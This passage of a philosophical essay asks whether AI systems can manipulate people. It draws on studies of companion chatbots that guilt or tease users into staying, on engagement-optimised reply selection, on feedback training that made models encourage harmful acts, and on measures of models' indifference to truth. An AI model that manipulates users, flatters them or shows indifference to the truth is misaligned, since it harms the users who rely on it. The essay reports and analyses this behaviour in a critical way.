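All five lines kept people talking longer, but not because people enjoyed the conversation more. The promise of "one more thing" worked by making people curious, while anger helped explain why they sent more messages in reply to the manipulative lines. Even a reply such as "You can't stop me" added to the message count. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that he or she wanted to leave.

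These experiments are more realistic than Williams's in that real people took part. But the researchers decided when participants said goodbye, and participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Guilt had no measurable effect, though it might have a larger effect on someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked just as well after five minutes as after 15.

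The last column of the table suggests that a better measure would solve only part of the problem. A company that marked down messages for making users want to leave the app would probably drop the line about grabbing the user's arm. It would keep "one more thing", which got the most messages from users and didn't significantly increase their desire to leave.

In De Freitas's own data, participants rated all five lines, including this one, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They apparently noticed something but didn't mind it enough to want to quit. This partly contradicts his claim, in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), that tactics like this are particularly pernicious because people aren't good at detecting them.

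### Did anyone choose these replies?

De Freitas and colleagues don't know how the replies arose. They suggest that the makers may have optimised the models for such behaviour or written prompts that ask for it, or that it may have emerged from fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). They also leave open whether the designers know how common the behaviour is.

Most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so the companies have a motive to keep users engaged. As De Freitas explains in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), a user who says goodbye gives the app advance notice that she is about to leave. A company that profits from her staying will be tempted to use that moment. But the motive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it, and selection could produce the same replies without anyone having thought about goodbyes.

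Chai's makers trained a second model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would keep the user engaged (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). The chatbot generated several candidate replies, four in one version, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. In tests on Chai's users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

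In one version of the system, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything afterwards. A reply of "Goodbye, take care" therefore failed if the user then left, while one that provoked an irritated "I said I'm leaving" succeeded. This could happen without anyone at Chai intending it. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they find a chatbot captivating, and they wanted users to enjoy themselves. The farewell experiments show that this assumption can fail, because "one more thing" made conversations longer without making them more enjoyable.

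This does not neatly explain the manipulative farewells, because Chai had the lowest rate of them among the five apps. However, two years had passed, and the company may have changed its methods. Williams and colleagues observe more broadly that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. They claim only that such training could have contributed.

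The mix of tactics in the apps also counts against the idea that the companies had selected replies for their effect on departing users. Telling users that they were leaving too soon and implying that the chatbot would suffer were the two least effective tactics in the experiment, yet they made up 55% of the manipulative replies. Hinting at something the user would miss was the most effective, but made up only 16%. The comparison is rough because the experiment tested only one wording of each tactic.

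Some of the replies may be good imitations of clingy characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai. Someone who creates a possessive boyfriend probably wants him to object when she leaves. Chai's developers also trained their 2023 chatbot on novels, because training it on ordinary conversations had made it dull, and lovers in novels seldom part calmly.

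Flourish gave no such replies, which De Freitas and colleagues take as evidence that an app's purpose affects how it behaves. The result does show that a companion app can let people leave without pressing them to stay. But Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in several ways besides its purpose, including how it makes money.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users discussing ChatGPT's flattery called it a deliberate business decision, while others blamed a side effect of training. Neither group could see how the company made its decisions, so their disagreement is evidence of what users suspect, not of what the company intended.

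The companies are in a better position to find out. Even a company that had never thought about farewells could repeat what the researchers did by saying goodbye to its chatbot 200 times and reading the replies.

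## Can a system without a mind lack concern?

Suppose a company says goodbye to its chatbot 200 times and finds that it often responds with pleas to stay. On Klenk's 2021 definition, this alone wouldn't show that the chatbot is a manipulator. The definition's first condition requires an influencer with an aim, and Klenk explains that the manipulator uses his method intentionally. A program that repeats whatever kept people talking may have no intentions.

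In his 2020 chapter, Klenk assumed that "intelligent software agents", such as the algorithm that arranges a Facebook feed, are agents in the relevant sense. He admitted that he couldn't fully defend this, but thought that treating them as agents helps to explain what they do, and that this explanatory value might be enough to justify treating them as agents in ethics too. By 2024 he no longer needed the assumption, because his account only required influence to be non-accidental, and a function can make it so.

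### From aims to functions

A thing's function is what it is there to do, and it can have a function without anyone intending it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them, so only the pumping is their function.

Klenk gives the example of a subscription that is hard to cancel, a design known as a "roach motel". Its function is to lock customers in, which explains why it is designed that way. Similarly, the function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people engaged. In an earlier post for Cardiff University, Klenk accepts that a recommender system "wants" your time only metaphorically, but he thinks the metaphor is based on what the system optimises for.

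Looking at a system's function helps even when someone did have bad intentions. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, said the site's makers knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology. But Klenk points out that the connection between Parker's intentions and what the site does to a particular user is tenuous and probably opaque.

A feature can also acquire a function after someone has built it. Suppose a gym lets people join online but makes them phone to cancel, only because nobody has built a cancellation page. Some members give up while on hold and stay, which is an accidental effect of the phone call. A year later, a developer offers to build the page, but her manager puts it off because cancellations are so low. The phone call now has the function of keeping members, because that effect explains why the gym still requires it.

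If functions can replace aims, though, they can also replace manipulative intent. Suppose an app keeps sending the false message "Your friends are waiting" because people believe it and open the app. The message then has the function of deceiving people. A defender of the trickery account could therefore say that a program manipulates when it has the function of producing faulty beliefs or emotions. In 2023, Carroll, Chan and colleagues similarly proposed calling a system manipulative if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was even willing to attribute simple beliefs and desires to a thermostat, as long as this helps predict what it will do.

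Klenk's account can classify recommender systems without examining their designers' intentions, which he considers an advantage. The advantage comes from using functions, and his rivals can use them too. The accounts differ only over systems that succeed without relying on anyone's mistakes. Suppose a recommender offers a viewer cookery videos she enjoys, and she is glad to have watched them. It doesn't have the function of leading her into mistakes, but on Klenk's account it still manipulates her, because a wish to reveal reasons to her doesn't explain its suggestions.

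### What concern would be in a machine

Klenk complains that the "watch next" system does not, metaphorically speaking, "stop to ask" whether an extremist video would show the viewer any reason to watch it. But no machine stops to ask anything, so this is a complaint about recommenders in particular only if some other machine could pass the test.

A smoke alarm seems to have something like concern for reasons. Its function is to get people out of a building by letting them know that there is smoke, which is a reason to leave. Suppose a café owner connects an identical siren to a timer to drive out the last customers at closing time. This siren makes the same noise and has the same effect, but it is there only because it makes people leave. Neither device has a mind, so a machine can have something like concern for reasons if it produces its outputs partly *because* they show people their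 reasons. Since Klenk explains a machine's aims by its function, he should be willing to explain its concern in the same way.

In an earlier paper, *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) proposed that artefacts embody values through their affordances, the actions that they make more likely in the circumstances. A chair affords sitting, for example, and a gun makes it more likely that a heated argument will end in a death. He rejected the view that technology embodies values because of its functional properties and its designers' intentions, objecting that this makes the values hard to know about and unable to change. On his account, a system might embody concern for reasons if it makes people more likely to see them.

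But this doesn't suit the lack-of-concern account, which is about why an influencer chose a method, not what the method makes likely. If two companies send out the same clear leaflet, and only one of them cares whether customers understand it, the leaflet makes understanding equally likely in both cases. Function is the better basis, although Klenk's worry about knowledge applies to it too. De Freitas and colleagues could count the manipulative farewells in companion apps but couldn't tell what had produced them.

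### Thermostats and speed bumps

A thermostat doesn't show anyone any reasons either. Klenk can exclude an ordinary thermostat because its purpose is to heat a room, not to influence people's decisions. But suppose an office manager programs one to let the temperature fall to 12 degrees at six o'clock so that everyone goes home. The cold now has the function of getting people to leave, but it gives them no information about why they should. Similarly, a speed bump would slow drivers just as well on a road where they had no need to slow down. Read literally, the 2024 definition counts both the programmed thermostat and the speed bump as manipulative.

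Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues mention the underlying difficulty in a footnote in Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). Baron requires a manipulator to have *insufficient* concern for the other person as an agent. A machine can have no concern, and so can a rock. But Pepp and colleagues suggest that a machine's lack of concern would be insufficient only if the machine were required, perhaps morally, to show more.

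Similarly, Aristotle said that we call an animal toothless only if animals of its kind should have teeth at its age. If "lacking concern" works like "toothless", it applies only to things that could or should have concern, and so not to thermostats.

However, something can be insufficient without having any duties, because the standard can come from the people who rely on it. A bridge is insufficiently strong if it can't hold the people who need to cross it. Similarly, a chatbot that advises people on their pensions could have insufficient regard for reasons, because its users, unlike drivers crossing a speed bump, depend on it to explain their options.

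This gives more plausible verdicts, but it creates a problem for Klenk's account. Whether people are entitled to be shown reasons was supposed to affect only whether manipulation is wrong, and it would now also help determine whether a machine is manipulating anyone at all. And if a bridge is too weak, we soon want to know what its engineers did. The designer-care account begins with the same question about a system's designers.

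### An obstacle in principle

Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines may face "a principled obstacle" to influencing people without manipulating them. Drawing on Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, he wrote that most artificially intelligent machines can't even comprehend causality, let alone what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. In a 2020 chapter, he had made the stronger claim that we can know a priori that some software manipulates, because an intention to maximise a behaviour necessarily crowds out any intention to reveal reasons for it.

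The smoke alarm is a problem for the argument about comprehension because it understands nothing, yet its function is to alert people to the reason they should leave. If we judge a machine's aims by its function but its concern by what it understands, we apply a double standard that every machine is bound to fail.

The claim about maximising is true of a system that will use anything that raises its score. But developers can limit a system's options, as the makers of the hypothetical social app could have done by excluding its two worst notifications. They can also reward a different outcome. A tutoring program built to maximise the number of pupils who can explain a proof afterwards would do best by showing them why the proof works.

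In a note in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) wrote that he was no longer sure whether a machine's inability to care makes it manipulative or means that the concept doesn't apply to it, just as the number seven is neither brave nor cowardly. In 2024 he called avoiding "an overly broad categorisation of generative AI systems as manipulative" a key challenge. If the inability to grasp reasons were enough to make a system manipulative, a chatbot would be manipulating you when it told you to see a doctor about your chest pain.

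The premise about comprehension is also less plausible now. Today's language models can usually explain why you should take a tablet with food, and can identify the flaw in a bad argument for skipping it. People disagree about whether this is understanding, but a functional account doesn't have to settle that. Developers now have systems that can tell people what reasons they have for acting, so "it couldn't have done otherwise" is a much weaker defence of a chatbot than of a thermostat.

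A system that can state reasons does not necessarily state them because they are reasons, and training can make it hard to tell whether it does. Philosophers of biology have a similar puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies, so it is unclear whether the snapping is for catching flies or for catching small, dark, moving things. Likewise, if human raters approve of clear explanations, training will favour explanations that are both clear and pleasing, and we can't tell whether their purpose is to be clear or to please until we see cases where the clearer explanation is less pleasing.

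In Williams and colleagues' study, a few simulated users rewarded encouragement, and for them pleasing advice differed from good advice. The model probably gave everyone else sensible advice because that won approval too.

### Manipulated, but by nobody

Klenk's 2022 chapter avoids the question of what machines can lack. He distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated and proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant way. "Behaviour" here includes beliefs and feelings.

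Klenk's main example is Othello, who kills his wife after Iago tricks him into thinking that she has been unfaithful. If Othello had got the same idea from a bad dream, the result would have been just as terrible, but he wouldn't have been a victim of manipulation. If Iago had been a robot, Klenk thinks Othello's belief would have been no less manipulated, because it would still have come from an injustice.

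An injustice can occur without anyone intending it. Klenk cites the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who describes how women in the 1970s could struggle to understand sexual harassment and tell others about it, because their society had no adequate way of talking about it. He argues that technology can contribute to injustice through its affordances. If people are entitled to the truth and a recommender system makes them more likely to believe that an election was rigged, those who come to believe it are manipulated. He says the same about residents who can't reach a public beach because the underpasses on the way are too low.

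The underpasses suggest that this account is too broad, because they obstruct people without influencing what anyone thinks or wants. Or suppose someone steals a woman's bicycle, and she is furious and takes the bus. The theft explains her anger and her bus ride, and neither would have happened without it, but the thief hasn't manipulated her. Klenk excludes some cases in which the injustice is only a distant cause. In an example from David Enoch, a hostage comes to love the piano because there is nothing else in her cellar. Klenk replies that she would have developed the same passion in similar circumstances without the injustice, but this reply doesn't exclude the bicycle theft.

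The account may also be too narrow, since flirting and nudging don't seem unjust. Klenk answers that even a trivial injustice is enough, and that manipulative behaviour is itself an injustice. But the second claim conflicts with his 2021 description of manipulative behaviour as morally neutral.

Klenk also argues from disagreement. Philosophers disagree about what makes something manipulation, and so did the participants in an unpublished experiment he ran with Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock, although the participants recognised the same stories as manipulation. Klenk thinks it unlikely that most of these people are wrong, because humans evolved to notice when others are cheating them, and he suggests that they are all responding to injustice. But people can recognise something reliably and still be wrong about what makes it so, much as most of us can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without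 being able to state the rule.

We can still usefully ask what has happened to the user separately from what the system is like. But we would need a theory of what users are entitled to if we answered in Klenk's way, and it would no longer matter whether anyone or anything lacked concern.

### Judging the influence

Pepp and colleagues also focus on the influence, but they want to keep the idea that a machine can be a manipulator. They describe three mutually incompatible approaches, none of which depends on whether machines have minds.

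One is to show that our existing concept already covers machines. Barnhill, for example, defines manipulation in terms of falling short of ideals, without mentioning the manipulator's mind. On its own, this definition is too broad. Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, and a thin streak of mud that looks like one frightens her. Daniel has left a relationship that revolved around drinking, and when he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, he wants to buy alcohol. Neither the mud nor the stranger manipulates anyone.

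Pepp and colleagues therefore add a necessary condition. A behaviour or feature manipulates people only if its tendency to influence them in that way partly explains why it occurs. The mud's resemblance to a crack frightens people, but their fear doesn't explain the resemblance. Facebook's algorithm meets the condition because it shows people an advertisement on the grounds that it is likely to affect their desires. Joan's expensive presents meet it too, since she gives them partly because of the guilt they cause.

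Klenk cites this as a view related to his own, and the condition plays much the same role as non-accidental influence does in his account. The accounts disagree about what must be wrong with the influence. Combining the condition with Barnhill's definition is a considerable improvement, because speed bumps then aren't manipulative, and neither is the recommender that offers someone cookery videos she is glad to have seen. But we then need to know what the ideals are, and the puzzle about the frog returns. An advertisement for shoes that a user can't afford may appear because it makes people want shoes, or because it makes them want shoes unwisely, and only the second explanation clearly meets the condition.

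Another approach is to treat talk of manipulative machines as loose but useful. Detectives say a crime scene "suggests" a struggle without believing that it is trying to tell them something. Calling an algorithm manipulative might likewise help us predict what it will do, or criticise and regulate its developers. Pepp and colleagues admit that such talk could also prove unhelpful.

They prefer a third approach, which follows the philosopher Sally Haslanger in asking what purposes a concept should serve. If we want a concept of manipulation partly to limit harmful influence, it should pick out things whose harmful features persist because they work, since these will go on doing harm. Trying to regulate streaks of mud would be pointless. And if the concept leaves out intentions, lawmakers don't have to make unreliable judgements about what someone was thinking.

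These are good reasons for a regulator to define manipulation this way, though they don't show that machines manipulate people in the ordinary sense. They also support Klenk less than they seem to, because a regulator could act on all of them without asking whether a system lacks concern.

### People who manipulate through machines

Perhaps only people manipulate, and machines are their tools. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* treats information technology this way. Baron made a similar point in reply to Allen Wood, who holds that the institution of advertising manipulates people. She thinks it is better to say that advertisers do.

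If this is right, the "watch next" feature may not require a functional extension. A company that wants people to keep watching, and doesn't care whether its recommender shows them any reason to, already meets both conditions of Klenk's 2021 definition. The recommender is the method the company uses. The extension makes a difference when the people in charge do care about that.

Suppose a health charity trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, sincerely believing that people give high ratings to answers that help them understand their illness. The chatbot learns to frighten users into following its advice. The charity isn't indifferent to reasons, so if only people can manipulate, nobody has manipulated these users.

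In another chapter of the collection, Sven Nyholm says that machines can treat people in a *manipulation-like* way, much as a robot can have the facial expressions that go with an emotion but feel nothing. He says only "manipulation-like" because manipulativeness, as Baron describes it, is a vice for which people are responsible, and a machine can't act for moral reasons or be responsible for what it does. Still, he rejects the view that machines are mere tools, and allows that a self-driving car is a sort of agent, since it gets itself from one place to another. He also rejects Amanda and Noel Sharkey's view that a technology deceives people if they end up with false ideas because of it, whatever its intentions.

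Responsibility seems the wrong test for whether a system can manipulate, since small children can manipulate people without being fully responsible for what they do. A better argument would be that machines have no aims, but the functional accounts dispute this. Whether the influence is called manipulation may not matter much to the user. Nyholm argues that technological manipulation threatens people's autonomy, relationships and understanding of the world, and he intends this argument to cover manipulation-like influence as well.

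He also thinks that people and machines can manipulate as a team. A military robot may operate by itself for a while, but people designed it, monitor it, update it and decide whether to keep using it. The health charity and its chatbot fit this description. The charity aims to influence patients, and the chatbot selects the methods without regard for the patients' reasons, so together they meet both of Klenk's conditions, although neither clearly does so alone. In the same collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt similarly compare manipulation by engagement-maximising systems to collective action that we can't trace to any individual's intentions.

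### Measuring indifference

If concern is a matter of function, we can test for it. A developer can make a language model give the same speech a thousand times to different audiences, which nobody can do with a politician.

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues apply Frankfurt's idea to language models in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). They calculate the correlation, *r*, between the probability a model assigns to a statement being true and whether it asserts the statement to a user. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |*r*|, so a score near 1 means that the model's assertions are only weakly correlated with those probabilities.

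In an invented example, four chatbots answer customers' questions about whether 20 tents are waterproof. Each chatbot internally assigns ten of the tents a 90% probability of being waterproof and the other ten a 10% probability.

| Chatbot | Says "yes" about the 90% tents | Says "yes" about the 10% tents | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Always lies | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | −1 | 0 |
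| Oversells | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Indifferent | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 1 |

The liar gets the same score as the honest chatbot because both keep track of the truth, so a low score doesn't show that a chatbot is trustworthy. A chatbot that said "yes" about every tent would have no score, because a correlation requires variation. Yet this is the answer one would expect from a salesman who doesn't care.

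Liang and colleagues found that training models on human feedback made them more indifferent to the truth, which is different from being indifferent to reasons. A countdown to the end of a user's streak can be accurate and still do nothing but pressure the user. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is mostly a plea, so their index, which measures only claims, would miss most of it. Conversely, a model might sincerely try to explain a medicine to someone and get the facts wrong.

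To measure indifference to reasons, a developer could adapt the question that separated the honest marketeer from the vote-seeking politician. She would give the model a goal, such as getting patients to take their tablets, and a choice between a clear explanation and a message that explains nothing. She would then vary how effective she says each one is. A model that always picks the more effective message treats explanations as one tool among others. If it gives up the explanation only when she says the other message is far more effective, the size of that gap roughly measures how much weight it gives to showing people their reasons.

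The developer would have to check more than whether the model recommends things only to people with good reason to want them, as the cafeteria manager does with his salad. They would also have to repeat the test after any further training on users' ratings, because a model that favors explanations now may stop favoring them if users rate something else more highly.

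## The designer-care account

A developer can take precautions by testing whether her model gives weight to people's reasons, and testing it again after each round of training. On the designer-care account, whether her system is manipulative depends partly on these precautions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this account in two sentences. One suggests tracing an algorithm's manipulativeness to its designer's mental state, without requiring the designer to have intended it. The other adds that an algorithm can be manipulative "simply when and because" its designer took too little care to make it avoid "manipulative ways of interacting with users". The encyclopedia credits two of the four rival answers to particular philosophers but names nobody who holds this one, and it doesn't seem to have a published defence.

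"When" means that the designer's carelessness is enough to make a system manipulative, and "because" means that it explains why the system is manipulative. A system designed to manipulate people is manipulative for the more familiar reason that its designer intended it to be. For all other systems, the account also needs an unstated "only when". Otherwise it would never imply that a system *isn't* manipulative, however many precautions its designer had taken.

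"Care" can mean concern for users or taking precautions. One designer might worry about her users but never test her app, while a colleague with no interest in them runs every test because his employer insists. The account makes more sense if it is about precautions, since people *take* care by doing things, although the encyclopedia's mention of a mental state suggests that the worried designer is the careful one.

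The closest published view, in Graff's (2025) *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, is about when online influence is wrong. Graff describes a fictional social media site, Sharely, whose algorithm shows Alice photos of her friends at parties and then an advertisement for concert tickets, because it has learnt that people like her tend to click at that point. Graff holds that Sharely's owners either knew or should have known that they were putting users' autonomy at risk, and calls this a form of negligence, but stays neutral on whether the influence is manipulation. The designer-care account makes a bolder claim by using much the same idea to answer the identification question.

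### The argument for it

The encyclopedia doesn't argue for the account, but this argument would support it:

1. A system is manipulative only if its manipulativeness comes from someone's mind.
2. The relevant mind is the designer's.
3. A designer can take too little care over how her system influences people without intending it to manipulate anyone.
4. Taking too little care is enough to make the system manipulative.

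If all four are true, a system can be manipulative although nobody meant it to be.

One of Graff's examples gives some support to the claim that a mind has to be involved. Alice has been looking at the same photos when her friend Brandon messages to invite her to the concert. She is just as anxious and may decide just as badly, but Brandon knows nothing about her state of mind, and we wouldn't say that he manipulated her. Harming someone's reasoning is therefore not enough for manipulation. As Graff acknowledges, though, the advertisement appears *because* of its effect on people like Alice, and Brandon's message doesn't. That difference, rather than Brandon's state of mind, may explain why he didn't manipulate her. Functional accounts of manipulation rely on it, so their defenders can deny that a mind is needed.

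Even if manipulation requires an intention, that intention might not be the designer's. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for an AI system's intention, including its designers, its user and its foreseeable effects. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, look for it in the system itself. They cite a proposal that a system aims at an outcome if it had other options, predicts that its action will bring the outcome about, can recognise when the outcome happens, and benefits from it. A chatbot might meet these conditions whatever its designer intended.

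The designer-care account avoids this dispute, since nobody doubts that designers have minds. It also works better for systems that act independently. We can't say a designer intended to send a message she never imagined, but we can ask whether she should have checked what her system was sending.

It is also easier to find out what precautions a company took, such as testing an app before releasing it, than what it intended. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen argue that Google has a manipulative state of mind, partly because it advised app makers who want to maximise revenue to consider several ways of making money. Graff replies that nothing can be learned from this advice about the kinds of influence Google has in mind, and that companies control their public statements too tightly for anyone to infer much from them.

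The claim that too little care is enough for manipulation needs the most support, because it doesn't seem to be true of people. Jongepier and Klenk quote an example from Baron, in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend and adds that she didn't mean to and hadn't realised she was doing it. The apology is strange, as if the speaker had misunderstood the word "manipulate". But a company could naturally tell its customers that its app had manipulated them, that it had never meant this to happen, and that it should have checked. We apparently require less of systems than of people before we call them manipulative. That supports the account, but it doesn't show that the app counts as manipulative because the company failed to check.

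### A missing aim and a missing precaution

The designer-care account is easy to confuse with Klenk's view, which he has called a negligence account. In Klenk's manuscript, however, the manipulator's lack of care concerns only how he influences people. He lacks care if the aim of showing someone reasons doesn't explain why his message reached her. The designer-care account concerns whether people failed to take precautions, while building the system, to stop it from going wrong.

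Suppose a revision app for schoolchildren tries out different reminders and keeps the ones that get the most pupils to open it. A careful designer bans false messages and guilt trips, tries the app on several hundred pupils and regularly reads a sample of its messages, while a careless designer does none of this. With either designer, the app might settle on telling pupils which tests are coming up, or it might learn to send reminders at one in the morning to pupils who have just had a bad mark, because they panic and open the app. No single message looks wrong, and the pattern emerges only once tens of thousands of pupils are using the app.

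| Designer | What the app does | Designer-care account | Lack-of-concern account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Tells pupils which tests are coming up | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Careful | Catches pupils when they panic | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Careless | Tells pupils which tests are coming up | Manipulative, read literally | Manipulative |
| Careless | Catches pupils when they panic | Manipulative | Manipulative |

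The app always picks its reminders because they get pupils to open it, so the verdict on the lack-of-concern account is the same throughout. Banning guilt trips removes some bad options, but showing pupils why they should revise still isn't the app's purpose. A designer who allowed only messages that did show them this would have a better case.

If the app were scored on how well pupils could explain the material afterwards, the last column would probably change to "not manipulative" in every row, even if the app had learnt that panic makes pupils study until they understand. In that case, the app would be like the zealot who keeps his recruits awake to help them see the truth. The designer-care verdicts wouldn't change, because they depend on the designers' precautions.

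The designer-care account is more plausible for the careful designer whose app tells pupils about their tests than for the careful designer whose app exploits panic, since the first app seems unobjectionable. The account also gives an odd result for the careless designer whose app turns out to be harmless.

### Careless designers who are lucky

Read literally, the account implies that this last app is manipulative, although it only tells children when their tests are. The account doesn't imply the same about pocket calculators. Their makers have presumably never thought about manipulation, but taking no precautions against it is sufficient when none are needed. An app that learns from its effect on children does need precautions, and its designer was lucky that nothing went wrong.

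The obvious repair is to require bad behaviour as well as carelessness. A system would then be manipulative, without anyone having meant it to be, if and only if:

- it interacts with users in manipulative ways; and
- it does so because its designer took too little care to prevent this.

We already treat drivers this way. Someone who reads her messages at the wheel and gets home safely has driven carelessly, but she hasn't injured anyone. Likewise, one of two equally careless designers can end up with a manipulative system while the other doesn't. Luck still plays a part, but this is no more puzzling than the fact that only some careless drivers hit someone.

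The word "because" now creates a problem familiar to lawyers. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a casualty doctor didn't examine a night watchman who had unknowingly drunk tea containing arsenic. The watchman died, but the hospital wasn't liable, because he would have died even with proper treatment. The careless designer whose app exploits panic may be in the same position. If the careful designer's trials couldn't reveal the pattern, trials by the careless designer wouldn't have revealed it either. Her carelessness then doesn't explain what the app does, so the repaired account doesn't count the app as manipulative.

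A weaker version of the account could require only that the designer's carelessness made this kind of behaviour more likely. Skipping every test surely does that, even if the tests would have missed this particular pattern. This version gives the verdict most people would expect, but under it the designer's failure explains less of what the app does to anyone.

### What the designer has to prevent

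The account defines a manipulative system in terms of "manipulative ways" of interacting. If it is also meant to specify which ways are manipulative, it is circular. The designer would have to take enough care to prevent whatever she had taken too little care to prevent, and nobody could write a test for that requirement.

The encyclopedia's example suggests a way to avoid the circularity. It describes influences that we would label as manipulation "had they been chosen deliberately by a human". We could first define manipulation by people, then call a system's way of interacting manipulative if it would be manipulation had a person chosen it.

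However, every dispute about how people manipulate then becomes a problem for this account. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each brings some things into view and leaves others in the dark. He adds that different definitions lead to different requirements for designers. In one of his examples, a digital health assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and tells her she should be ashamed of ordering a certain meal. Two designers may be equally diligent in responding to this case, yet at most one of them will prevent the right thing. A designer who thinks manipulation is always hidden might add a note explaining why the assistant made the remark, while one who thinks pressure can be manipulative would have to remove the remark.

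Klenk discusses a proposal to define manipulation as broadly as possible, which may seem the safe choice, but objects that it could overburden designers with requirements. For example, a designer who tried to avoid every non-rational influence would struggle even to pick a colour for a button.

We also need to specify why the imaginary person chooses the message. A friend might text "Your streak ends at midnight" as a kindness, while a salesman might text the same words to make someone anxious. The fairest comparison is with a person who chooses the message for the same reason the system kept it, namely its effect on users. But by Klenk's definition, someone who sends a message only because it works is manipulating people. Nearly everything an engagement-maximising system does would then count as a manipulative way of interacting, and few precautions would help apart from changing what it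 maximises. The designer-care account is easier to apply if manipulation is defined as trickery or pressure, since a designer can check for false claims and penalties for leaving.

Another solution is to describe the forbidden behaviour without imagining a person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is concerned with assistants that subvert users' capacity for rational deliberation in a non-transparent way, where one could reasonably expect this to benefit the AI system, its designers or a third party more than the user. As a test for designers, this would miss a chatbot that openly begs people to stay, though the book treats covertness as a common but not necessary feature of manipulation.

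The phrase "reasonably expect" causes a further problem because it already limits the forbidden behaviour to effects that someone could have foreseen. The designer-care account would then require considering foreseeability again when judging whether the designer should have prevented those effects. It would be simpler to define the behaviour by its effects on users and consider foreseeability only when judging the designer.

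### The same chatbot from two companies

If we can identify manipulative ways of interacting without mentioning the designer, we may not need to include the designer in the definition. Two companies release identical companion chatbots, which have learnt to bring up something that worries the user whenever she seems about to log off. The first company tested its chatbot for a year with methods that would usually have caught this behaviour but happened not to. The second released its chatbot after an afternoon's work. According to the designer-care account, only the second company's chatbot is manipulative. The account therefore implies that a woman who used both chatbots, and stayed up late worrying because of each, was manipulated only by the second.

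Identical things can differ because of their history. A perfect copy of a banknote, for example, is still counterfeit. Whether a person's act is manipulative also depends on more than what the target experiences. Joan's gifts to relatives who neglect her may be manipulative even though a generous aunt's identical gifts aren't.

But Joan and the aunt are trying to get different things from their relatives, whereas both companies want the same thing from their users, and their chatbots use the same methods to get it. The companies differ only in the tests they ran. Who made a banknote matters because a banknote is supposed to come from a particular bank. But a user who asks whether a chatbot is manipulative wants to know what it will do to her, and the developer's records are at best indirect evidence of that.

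Accounts that focus on the influence treat the two chatbots alike. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Jessica Pepp and colleagues explain their view that manipulation doesn't require intention. The piece gives the example of an engineer who never intended Instagram's algorithm to work as it does. On this view, the algorithm can still manipulate people if its effect on them helps explain what it recommends, however diligent the engineer was.

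The designer-care account also implies that a system isn't manipulative if it exploits people even though its designers took every reasonable precaution. The best reply is that the duty to take care continues after the product goes on sale. If users complain that the chatbot upsets them every evening, reasonable care requires the company to investigate. The account would therefore excuse the chatbot only while nobody could reasonably have discovered the problem.

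Releasing a system that nobody knows how to test for manipulation may also be careless, since designers who know about this gap can't claim to be surprised if the system manipulates people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023 that we can't rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers' intent, because there is no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable way to measure it.

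These replies greatly reduce the number of harmful systems that the account counts as non-manipulative. But they also imply that a chatbot can become manipulative when the company receives its first complaint, even though the software and its conversations have not changed. It makes sense that the company would begin to be at fault then, but it is strange to say that its users would only then begin to be manipulated.

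### When there is no single designer

Most software has many designers. In the company that makes the revision app, one team might write the reminders while another builds the tool that decides when to send them. The writers check that the reminders are accurate and friendly, and the other team checks that they arrive on time. Neither team is in a position to notice that the reminders are reaching pupils when they panic. Graff quotes Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers, who observe that a harm may be foreseeable for a group even though none of its members could reasonably have foreseen it.

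In such a case, the company may have been careless even though each employee was careful, because it never asked anyone to look at the app as a whole. The care account has an advantage here, because a company can certainly fail to carry out a check, whereas philosophers disagree about whether it can have intentions of its own.

However, if a company can be careless when nobody in it is, the app's manipulativeness doesn't come from anyone's mind, and the first step of the argument for the account is false. A defender would do better to drop that step and claim only that manipulation by a system requires a failure by the people or organisation responsible for it. But then it is less clear why a system can be manipulative only if someone else has failed.

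Other people may change a system after its release. In the experiments on training chatbots with users' ratings, Meta had already safety-trained the model, and the harmful behaviour appeared only after the researchers trained it further. If a company carelessly gave a carefully made model such further training, the account should apply to that company's precautions. The original designer may still be at fault for making a foreseeable misuse too easy. "The designer" therefore has to include everyone who shapes how the system influences people, and several of them can be careless at once.

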